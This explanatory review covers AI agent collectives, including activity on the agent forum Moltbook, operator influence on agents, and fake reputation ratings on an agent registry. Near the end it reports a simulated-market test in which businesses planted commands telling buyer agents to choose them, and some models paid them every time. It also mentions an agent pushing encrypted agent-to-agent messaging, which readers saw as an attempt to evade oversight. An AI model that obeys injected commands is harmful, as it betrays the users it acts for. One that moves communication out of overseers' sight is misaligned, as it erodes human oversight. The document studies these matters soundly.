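Factual claims give a clearer test, because a group can be wrong about them whatever its model prefers. Dhayalkar's claims included common myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Simulated groups on four of the eight models usually came to believe the false claims they discussed. In groups of 12 real agents, the average final belief in false claims was 73% on Qwen2.5 7B and 14% on Llama 3.1 8B. Dhayalkar assigned the agents their starting beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that these groups did worse than a lone agent would have.

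It does show that the effect of a single exchange can be a poor guide to how a long discussion will end. Averaged over all the starting beliefs, an exchange between two Qwen2.5 7B agents lowered their belief in false claims by 2.5 percentage points. But after 30 rounds, 83% of the simulated groups using that model believed the false claims. How far an exchange shifts two agents' beliefs, and in which direction, depends on what they already believe. A group can drift into a range of beliefs where each further exchange makes a false claim seem more likely to its members.

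## What did AI agents do on a social network of their own?

For a few weeks, AI agents wrote an enormous number of posts and comments on the forum Moltbook. Their attention rose and faded much like people's attention on Reddit and Twitter, but they rarely answered one another. Unlike in the experiments described so far, no researcher chose these agents or decided what they would see.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026, after having an AI assistant write its code. Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and said Moltbook's team would join its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

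### How Moltbook works

Moltbook copies Reddit's design. An agent posts in a topic community, called a "submolt", and other agents vote the post up or down, comment on it or reply to comments. Votes also count toward the author's karma, a running score for the account. The feed can sort posts by newest first or by votes. Agents can follow one another and subscribe to submolts, and every new agent starts in five default ones.

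The recurring task that brings agents back to the site originally ran every four hours. The site changed this to every 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one group of agents. On each visit, the agent fetches the 25 newest posts, comments on three that interest it, upvotes whatever it found interesting and follows agents it has upvoted several times. When it posts or comments, it may have to solve a sum written in scrambled text within five minutes, a test meant to keep people out.

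Small details in such instructions may have large effects. Every posting example in the site's files used the submolt "general", and 63% of all posts in the first 40 days ended up there. But 64% of the posts in "general" were automated messages for creating digital tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that the submolt's share would have been about 23% without them.

### Eight months of activity

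*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, from the site's launch to 6 October 2026. The record contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of the 1.5 million accounts registered in the first weeks. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

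Attention was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts got a large share of it. Fewer than 0.5% of posts had 100 comments or more, but they held about 62% of all comments. Among these posts, the number of discussions falls with size, following a power law with an exponent of about 2.22. If the law held exactly, one in 17 of them would have at least 1,000 comments. With Reddit's exponent of 1.7 to 1.9, it would be between one in five and one in eight, so very large discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. A lognormal curve, whose tail thins out faster, fits the eight months of data better than a power law does.

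Spam bots also flooded about 34,000 posts, which held around half of all the comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues removed these posts before fitting their curves.

Attention to posts faded as they aged. The growth in a post's comment count each half hour, relative to the comments it already had, fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the post's age. An earlier study had found the same pattern on Twitter. At exactly 1/t, a ten-hour-old post would grow at a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The fitted exponent was −1.23, which makes it about a seventeenth. The curve was similar for posts from each month between February and August, even though most of the agents had left by August.

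### Why did upvotes lag behind comments?

The clearest departure from Reddit was in how upvotes grew with the size of a discussion:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

On Reddit, a post's upvotes are roughly proportional to its comments. On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, and a post with a hundred times as many comments has 38 times as many.

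De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more downvotes, so that upvotes alone give the wrong picture. But only 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes were downvotes, and subtracting them left the exponent at 0.79.
- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the discussion. Authors with more karma did get more upvotes, but the exponent stayed below 1 among authors with low karma (0.91), medium karma (0.84) and high karma (0.67).
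- **Timing.** Votes might stop early while comments keep arriving. But of the upvotes and comments that posts had after three days, more than 98% of each had arrived within 24 hours. When posts were the same age, the exponent was even lower, at about 0.67.
- **Arguments.** Disagreement might attract replies but not approval. But the exponent was slightly lower in discussions where agreement outweighed disagreement (0.75) than in the rest (0.81).

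Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the scarcity of upvotes, that the agents' checklist included commenting from the start but not upvoting. This could not explain why the exponent was below 1, though. If agents had upvoted half as often in every discussion, large or small, an exponent of 1 would have stayed at 1.

The four tests don't cover another possible cause, repeated commenting. An agent can comment on a post many times but can presumably upvote it only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 58,747 cases in which one agent left at least five comments in another agent's thread. If this happens more in large discussions than on Reddit, comments would grow faster than votes. Counting commenters instead of comments would test this.

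### Did the agents talk to one another?

Researchers measure reciprocity in a network as the share of one-way links that are returned. Ann's comment on Bill's post creates a link from Ann to Bill, which Bill returns by commenting on something Ann wrote. Published figures for Moltbook range from 2.9% to 19.7%.

The highest figure comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), as reported in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026). The others come from *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents, and the 40-day study by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

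| Study | Period | Interactions counted | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Replies between agents | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Launch to 4 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | Launch to 28 February | Comments between pairs of agents | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Launch to 9 March | Interactions between pairs of agents | 3.3% |

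Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since counting replies to comments gives agents more ways to return a link. The difference in periods probably matters more. Li, Ma and colleagues' data end on 4 February, the day before the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes. On 5 February alone, Ayan recorded 4.4 million comments. A large number of comments to strangers adds many links that nobody returns. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to apply the same definition to each week.

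Many agents also left before they could answer. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting by the last two days of the 40-day study. Few agents therefore had the long future that makes helping strangers worthwhile in the donation game.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 30–60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter. The Twitter figure is for follows, which last until cancelled, so it isn't closely comparable with a figure for comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) made a more direct comparison, looking at patterns of comments among three users on both Moltbook and Reddit. Most patterns were more common on Reddit, including those in which users answered each other. Only the pattern in which one user comments on two others and neither answers was more common on Moltbook.

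Some agents interacted with the same agent more than once. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 448,238 interactions along 209,504 one-way links in the first week, or just over two per link. But several comments under a single post could produce the same average, so this is weak evidence of lasting relationships.

### How deep did conversations go?

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with comments were flat, meaning that every comment replied directly to the post. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were flat.

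The samples explain most of this difference. A thread with one comment has to be flat, and the typical thread in the 40-day study had only two commenters. That study also missed some nested replies, because the site's interface did not return deep threads in full. Larger threads usually had some replies to comments, but their longest chain was typically three comments, and a thread with ten times as many comments was only about 25% deeper.

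In the 40-day study, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread, while on Reddit 30–40% take part in theirs. Replies came quickly or not at all. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports that 9.4% of comments received a reply within five minutes, and only 9.8% within an hour.

Many posts were meant to create or manage digital tokens, not to start a conversation. Ayan found that these made up 62.8% of posts in the first two months. Most were "minting" messages, lines of code that claim tokens, which outside software then credits to the agent. Only 8.2% of these posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. This largely explains why Feng and colleagues found no comments on 65.6% of posts.

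Ayan argues that token posts also explain much of the low reciprocity and shallow threads in earlier studies. That seems less likely, because about 84% of comments were on ordinary posts, and Holtz found shallow threads in the first four days, before most of the minting. Feng and colleagues traced about 60% of the minting in their data to a single day, 9 February.

The studies also reached different conclusions about whether comments were related to the posts they answered. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments shared almost no words with their posts, and a classifier detected no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. Ayan compared meanings instead of words and found that comments were closer to their own posts than to random ones. Both findings can be true because a short comment on a long post will share few of its words even if it is relevant, and a comment like "Great point,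 welcome!" can suit a post without supporting or disputing anything in it.

### Votes that almost never punished

The Moltbook studies all found that agents hardly ever downvoted. Downvotes made up 0.6% of votes on posts in the 40-day study and 0.31% over eight months, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments in the 40-day study received a downvote.

Karma almost never fell, so it couldn't be used to spot bad conduct. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to find the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Those accounts had received a total of 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Karma was also a poor guide to participation. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts.

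Some agents did object in words when minting messages spread into communities about other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in those communities that discussed the messages, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the messages. These complaints are closer than the votes to the gossip that sustained cooperation in laboratory groups. But they are very few compared with the roughly 600,000 minting messages in the same data, and Feng and colleagues don't report whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

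### Did karma change what agents did next?

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each agent, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with only five points.

These numbers don't show that upvotes led to more posting. If upvotes had no effect and the top post came at a random point, the expected share would be a little under 50%. An agent with a single post always scores zero. Agents that stayed longer also had more time to collect karma and to post. A convincing test would compare agents that received upvotes with similar agents that did not.

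Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts that were less like their profile descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents' posts became less like their profiles in their first week anyway, so upvotes may not have been the reason.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether an agent's later posts became more like its earlier upvoted posts, and found no more movement in that direction than in a random baseline. Agents' posts also did not adapt to those of the agents they interacted with. The two studies measured different things, since an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards what was popular. But Li, Li and Zhou had a baseline, so theirs is the better evidence on whether karma shaped what agents wrote.

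Changes to the site's instructions had clearer effects, though not always for the reasons given. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits but ignore general advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. Their best example of a limit is a cap on newcomers' activity that began on 8 February. After that, new agents' average number of actions on their first day fell from 33 to 4. But the next day, according to Ayan, 73,750 agents made their first post and 96% of all posts were about tokens. Many newcomers were probably there only to mint tokens and would have commented little even without the cap.

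Around 1 March, the site rewrote the checklist. The new version told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and posts per day fell by 48%. Because this was advice rather than a limit, the drop doesn't fit the rule well. The new checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. These figures cover only four days after the change.

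### Do similar curves have similar causes?

De Marzo and colleagues attribute Moltbook's human-like patterns to agents that follow majorities and prefer popular content. Both tendencies appear in laboratory experiments, but neither is needed to produce a heavy tail.

Two of the same researchers showed this with data from another site, a small public wiki that AI agents used in June 2026 to share answers to a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) presents a model in which an agent starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and edits the same page. The simulated agents have no preference for good or popular pages, but each edit puts a page back at the top of the list of recent edits, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. The model predicted that 2.8% of pages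 would attract at least 20 agents, and 3.1% did.

Something similar could happen on Moltbook, where the order of the feed determines what agents see. At 10,000 posts a day, the newest 25 posts cover less than four minutes. On the busiest day in February, they covered about six seconds. An agent that reads only the newest 25 will comment on a post almost at once or never, however good the post is. This could explain the very fast replies, but not the posts that kept attracting comments for days. Those posts may have kept attracting comments because of the ranking by votes, their quality or bots.

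The curves also can't show whether users were herding, because Moltbook has no comparison group like the Music Lab participants who saw no download counts. Its data also mix autonomous agents with accounts whose posts people may have dictated. A better test would be to give randomly chosen posts an extra upvote and measure how later votes change, which none of these studies did on Moltbook. In a 2013 experiment on a human platform, one such vote made a further upvote 32% more likely.

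## How much of the activity on Moltbook was the agents' own?

Nobody has reliably measured how much of Moltbook's content came from the agents themselves. Language models probably wrote most of the text, since there was far too much for people to type. But people chose many of the topics, ran some accounts in bulk and sometimes posted by hand. The main attempt to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour has serious flaws.

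A pattern counts as emergent among agents only if people did not put it there. When fifty agents praise a new religion, we learn how agents influence one another if each agent read about it and joined in, but we learn only about the operator if one operator told all fifty to praise it.

Many cases fall between human text and AI text. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told reporters there was "some kind of middle thing", which AI writes after a person has set the topic (Fortune). According to *Best Of Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, operators' instructions must have ranged from posting about anything to copying out finished text. The blog's follow-up post, *Moltbook*, searched for actual prompts and found only four, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy".

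### Separating agents from operators by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. An agent that posts only on its scheduled visits, which were originally at least four hours apart, should post at fairly even intervals. An operator who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals less regular.

To measure this, Li took every agent with at least five posts, listed the gaps between them and calculated

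coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Li left out comments because an agent may reply whenever another agent mentions it. Li classified a result below 0.5 as autonomous, one above 1 as human-influenced, and anything in between as ambiguous.

Here are two invented agents that each post five times between 8 a.m. and midnight:

| Invented agent | Posting times | Gaps in hours | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
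|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8:00, 12:00, 16:30, 20:30, 24:00 | 4, 4.5, 4, 3.5 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 8:00, 8:30, 9:00, 10:00, 24:00 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Both post equally often, but Li's method would class A as autonomous and B as human-influenced.

Li's data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and include 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents. The method can only classify agents that posted at least five times, which excludes 82% of them. It classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The autonomous group is about 1,500 agents, or 2.7% of all agents in the data.

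These shares depend heavily on how Li did the calculation. In an earlier version, dated five days before, Li used ten days of data, required only three posts, and found 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Threads started by autonomous agents drew more comments on average than those started by human-influenced ones in that version (24.8 against 21.8), but fewer in the revision (14.7 against 24.3).

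### What else can break the rhythm?

An agent can wake on a fixed schedule and still post irregularly, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p, independently each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). If the agent posts on one visit in five, this is about 0.89, which counts as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it has to post on more than three visits in four, although no person has interfered in either case.

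The site's outage causes a bigger problem, because it can make regular agents look irregular. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after researchers found its database open to anyone. (The start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart.) An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of 1.45, so it counts as human-influenced. Li's account of the calculation mentions dropping gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention dropping the outage. In two shorter periods after the restart, Li found that 47.9% and then 39.3% of agents posted regularly, far more than the 15.3% for the whole fortnight. The change to a 30-minute cycle on 5 February would also have made some agents look irregular.

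Very active accounts can post irregularly even when no person is typing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly but at machine speed.

The method can also fail in the other direction, because an operator can schedule prompts at even intervals, or write standing instructions once and leave the agent to follow them. *Behavioral Determinants* shows how much such instructions affect what an agent writes. The experiment ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about 400 times on a fixed schedule. Five of them ran on the same model and differed only in the file that described their personality. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while the one told to explain things averaged 261. A third, told to be contrarian, used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the agent with the default file.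 Nobody had to prompt these agents for each post, but their operators had decided in advance what kind of posts they would write.

Even the agents that Li classed as autonomous don't fit the four-hour cycle well. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while a four-hour cycle allows six visits a day. Many may have been running on faster schedules or simple scripts.

Li did not know how any of the agents had been prompted, so the method had to be checked indirectly. In the earlier version, agents with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts. Neither link held in the revision, so the main remaining check was the outage. The site had reset every agent's access key, and operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.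 Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

This is weak support. The 36.9% roughly matches the overall figure in the paper's earlier version, but the revised overall figure is 54.8%. Any agent that posted both before and after the outage also has a very long gap in its record, which makes it look irregular. Li draws the opposite conclusion elsewhere in the paper, explaining the high share of regular agents after the restart by saying that they resumed before operators returned. A quick return shows only that an operator was paying attention, since even a fully autonomous agent needed a person to reconnect it.

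### Who started the famous posts?

Six themes had made Moltbook famous, including a mock religion about lobsters called Crustafarianism. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post or comment with matching keywords, checked the timing of its author's activity, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
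|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people were behind most of what reached the headlines. That may well be true, but this is weak evidence for it. Only 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, so four first authors drawn at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time.

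The declines in these themes are also hard to interpret. Li argues that themes shrank because operators had stopped pushing them. But the phrase "my human" declined more than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, even though it echoes the site's own suggestion that agents share how they had helped their human. Promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total after the outage, which left a smaller share for everything else. The keywords were also loose, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for hostility, so the first post that matched a theme's keywords may not have started that theme.

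The operator of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it had started the religion "while I slept", which conflicts with Li's conclusion. Astral Codex Ten later doubted the operator's account, suspecting that a human had guided the agent or that a prompt had kept it on the subject. The timing of the agent's posts can't show which account is right.

Some individual cases are clearer. According to Li, Stewart found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. One prominent agent, Eudaemon_0, campaigned for encrypted messages between agents, which alarmed people who read it as an attempt to escape oversight. The agent's operator was the maker of the messaging app it recommended.

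### Does human influence fade as agents reply?

Li also measured how threads change as agents reply to a post that a person may have prompted. In 267 threads with replies to comments, posts by human-influenced agents averaged 119 words, comments on those posts 65, and replies to those comments 16. For autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. From these declines, Li calculated that human influence has a half-life of 0.58 levels of conversation, compared with 0.72 for the character of autonomous threads.

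Length is a poor measure of influence, though. A ten-word reply can repeat a planted idea perfectly, and comments on most forums are shorter than posts. The averages also don't fit a half-life of 0.58 levels. The first drop should be more than three times the second, but in the human-influenced threads the drops were 54 and 49 words. A better test would be whether the replies kept to the planted topic or repeated its claims.

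### Owners, bulk accounts and people posing as agents

The evidence for bulk operation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those Li had collected up to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with a usable timestamp were posted that day, at more than one a second. When two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li takes this as evidence of a single operator's script, although the comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. The four accounts' share of all comments on the site was probably much smaller than 32%, since Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on the busiest day that week, and Ayan recorded even more.

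Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, but most of those agents never posted, so the finding doesn't show that a few people wrote everything, as is often assumed. Li's first dataset has 22,020 agents that posted or commented, and 18,651 owner accounts on X. If those accounts belong to the owners of those agents, most active agents had an owner account to themselves. One person could still have used several such accounts, and 31% of the accounts had no followers.

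People could also write posts with a simple web request. Until Wiz's researchers reported the open database, outsiders could take over any account or rewrite any post, and the researchers edited a post to prove it. Quartz reported that a Wired reporter also got in and posted, using ChatGPT to work out the commands. Checking owners did not always prevent impersonation, because one person got the real Grok account on X to vouch for a false Grok on Moltbook.

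A person can use a language model to solve the sums in scrambled text that the site introduced later in February. The sums also don't prevent an agent from solving them itself and then posting what its operator dictated.

### How few accounts can set the tone

A handful of accounts can make a whole community seem to hold a view, even when nobody is faking anything. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied posts from 19 April to 3 May in which agents spoke as a group. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if it referred to AI agents as "we" or in a similar way and also did at least two of three things: describe a shared situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or state what agents deserve or are threatened by.

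Only 26 of the 227 authors analysed made any strong claims of group identity. Two of them made 44% of the claims, and five made 62%. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, compared with 3.0% of posts not about news, but a single author made 46% of the claims about law and regulation. In a statistical model better suited to so few claims, the link between legal news and identity claims was no longer clear.

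The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled the posts, and when a second model checked 50 of the claims the first had found, it confirmed only 19. Cha and Kim also can't tell whether an author was human, or whether the busiest authors had prompts that favoured the subject. There is no sign that these authors persuaded others, since strong claims attracted no more comments than other posts of the same kind, but a reader could easily have mistaken the output of five accounts for a mood shared by thousands.

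### Theatre, or something to learn from?

One reading is that people staged most of the episode. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quoted *MIT Technology Review*, which called it "more puppetry than autonomy", and an industry executive who said that nothing happened there without explicit human direction. The executive is right that people set up the agents and gave them their characters, but the claim goes too far as a description of each post. Astral Codex Ten's author asked an agent to take part and found that its comments resembled all the others, so the typical Moltbook comment did not need a human to write it.

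On the other reading, what the agents did with the material is interesting wherever it came from. Willison was entertained by how they coaxed one another into talking like the machines in science fiction. But training could also explain this, because the models had all learned from an internet full of stories about conscious machines. Thousands of agents could therefore produce the same themes without influencing one another, so ruling out human prompting would not be enough to show that a pattern was emergent.

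Astral Codex Ten proposed a more practical test: whether posts have causes and effects outside the performance. For example, if a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether its followers stop using them at work. The verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". Most projects had attracted no one but the agents that founded them, and only two other agents had offered to join a proposed strike.

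One promising exception began with an agent whose operator had set it up to give reminders of Islamic prayer times. It started commenting on other subjects like a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 then took up an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off, apparently from this agent, and mentioned it constantly. The blog's author suspected that a messaging app kept the idea in Eudaemon_0's prompt. A person had supplied the starting point, but apparently nobody had planned for the idea to spread between agents.

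Laboratory studies also rely on planted material, such as the stubborn agents in the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. Those researchers knew which agents they had planted, but on Moltbook only the operators know, and almost none of them have published their prompts.

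## Can ratings of AI agents be believed?

Ratings of AI agents are weak evidence wherever anyone can open new accounts at almost no cost. Moltbook's karma carried little information because agents hardly ever downvoted anything. On ERC-8004, a public registry where agents can look up one another's records, most ratings seem to come from coordinated accounts, and almost none include evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent.

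### The price of a fresh start

People escaped bad reputations by changing names long before AI agents existed. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who claimed an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved on to other groups. After a similar hoax, a group for parents of premature babies began checking that members were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

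Friedman and Resnick modelled the problem as a prisoner's dilemma between strangers. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both score 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated, but when new names are free, a cheat can gain 2 points every round by taking a new one.

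One answer is to make newcomers "pay their dues". In a simple version, established players cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway and get fair treatment from the next round on. An established player who cheats another gains 1 extra point. But if it then changes its name, it loses 1 point as a newcomer in the next round instead of gaining 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average to a player with at least an even chance of staying for another round.

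Honest newcomers face the same distrust as dishonest ones. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where a few players are malicious or occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. A better scoring method can't remove the need for this distrust as long as participants can freely take new names.

### Which rules can resist copies?

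A seller can manufacture a good record. Suppose that on the cup marketplace, Ann and Cara have both rated Alder highly and vouched for each other, while nobody has rated Birch. Birch's owner then opens two accounts and has them rate Birch highly and vouch for each other. Birch now has the same pattern of ratings and vouching around it as Alder. Any rule that uses only this pattern must give the two suppliers the same score, and a third fake account will usually put Birch ahead.

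Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric rule can stop accounts from improving their rank by adding fake copies of themselves. A rule is symmetric if it treats all accounts alike and uses only the ratings between them. Examples are a simple average and PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), include a stronger version of the result, which holds even if an account may add only one fake copy.

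A rule that resists copies therefore has to start from particular accounts. The café's agent could begin with the accounts it already trusts, add the accounts that those trust, and so on. It would then ignore Birch's two fakes, because no chain of trust leads to them. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls this kind of personalisation necessary for a rule to be proof against copies.

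One such rule, called max-flow, treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose the café trusts Birch up to 5 and Alder up to 4, and Birch trusts Alder up to 3. Alder can receive 4 directly and 3 through Birch, so its score is 7, while Birch's is 5. Birch can't raise its own score above 5 by creating fake accounts, however many it makes. But it can lower Alder's score by splitting into two accounts, one that receives the café's trust and another that passes trust to Alder. Nothing flows from the first to the second, so Alder's score falls to 4 and Birch ranks first.

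PathRank, which ranks each account by its single best chain of trust from the starting point, also prevents this trick. Under both rules, however, there is no longer one public score for everyone, and a newcomer whom nobody trusts has no score at all.

### ERC-8004, a registry open to everyone

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. The standard has registries for identities and feedback. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

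| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
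| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% never had a link to a file describing the agent. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

A rating consists of a whole number, a count of decimal places and two tags describing what the number measures. For example, one software kit records revenue of $150.00 as 15,000 with two decimals. The reviewer can add a link to a file with details such as proof of payment. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, including one the owner has just opened.

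A buyer's software gives the registry a list of reviewers, and optionally a tag, and gets back a simple average of their ratings. The registry has no official score. The ratings being averaged are often on different scales. Among the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median is 4 and about a quarter are 86 or higher, evidently because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. The laboratory agents that gossiped in single digits also cooperated far less when the digits had no agreed meaning.

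A simple average is also fragile, because a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target t:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that attack, but not a series of perfect scores. Raising the average to t would then take

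n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. On tags that use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed just one. Agents on the three blockchains had only two to seven ratings each on average, so there was little honest feedback to outweigh.

Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to some of the agents on Base, and the median agent in this group had received $0.70. That is a small amount, but it is 259 times what a fake rating costs. It is not known whether any buyer has lost money because of a fake rating.

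The ERC-8004 specification warns that averaging ratings from all reviewers invites Sybil attacks, and it leaves other services to decide which reviewers count. Xiong and colleagues found that the promised systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist, although one project, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base.

### How many reviewers were really fake?

A new blockchain account needs a little money for fees. To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source.

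This method could mislabel honest reviewers. People who buy cryptocurrency on an exchange often receive it from a wallet that also pays thousands of other customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges. A platform that gives new users starting money could also make strangers look like a group.

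Coordinated ratings may still be honest. A monitoring service that checks whether thousands of agents respond and posts the results from several accounts would produce much the same pattern. The flagged ratings also didn't always raise scores, as simple self-promotion would. Among agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

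The method also misses some fakes because it doesn't link accounts that received their first money through a smart contract. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewers that way. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction.

For the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour is better evidence than their funding that the ratings come from one source. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of those were exactly 70. The shares of flagged reviewers may be too high, but a buyer who averaged all the ratings on that blockchain would have relied mostly on one source.

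### What do agents do with what they read?

False ratings do harm only if buyers believe them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents as buyers in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including a Michelin guide listing, "50,000+ satisfied customers" with invented reviews, and warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others inserted commands telling agents to choose them.

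Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strongly worded command raised the average number of payments Gemini made to the manipulative restaurant to 1.6 out of a possible 3. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent that restaurant every payment when given such a command. False credentials and invented reviews were especially effective on the two small models.

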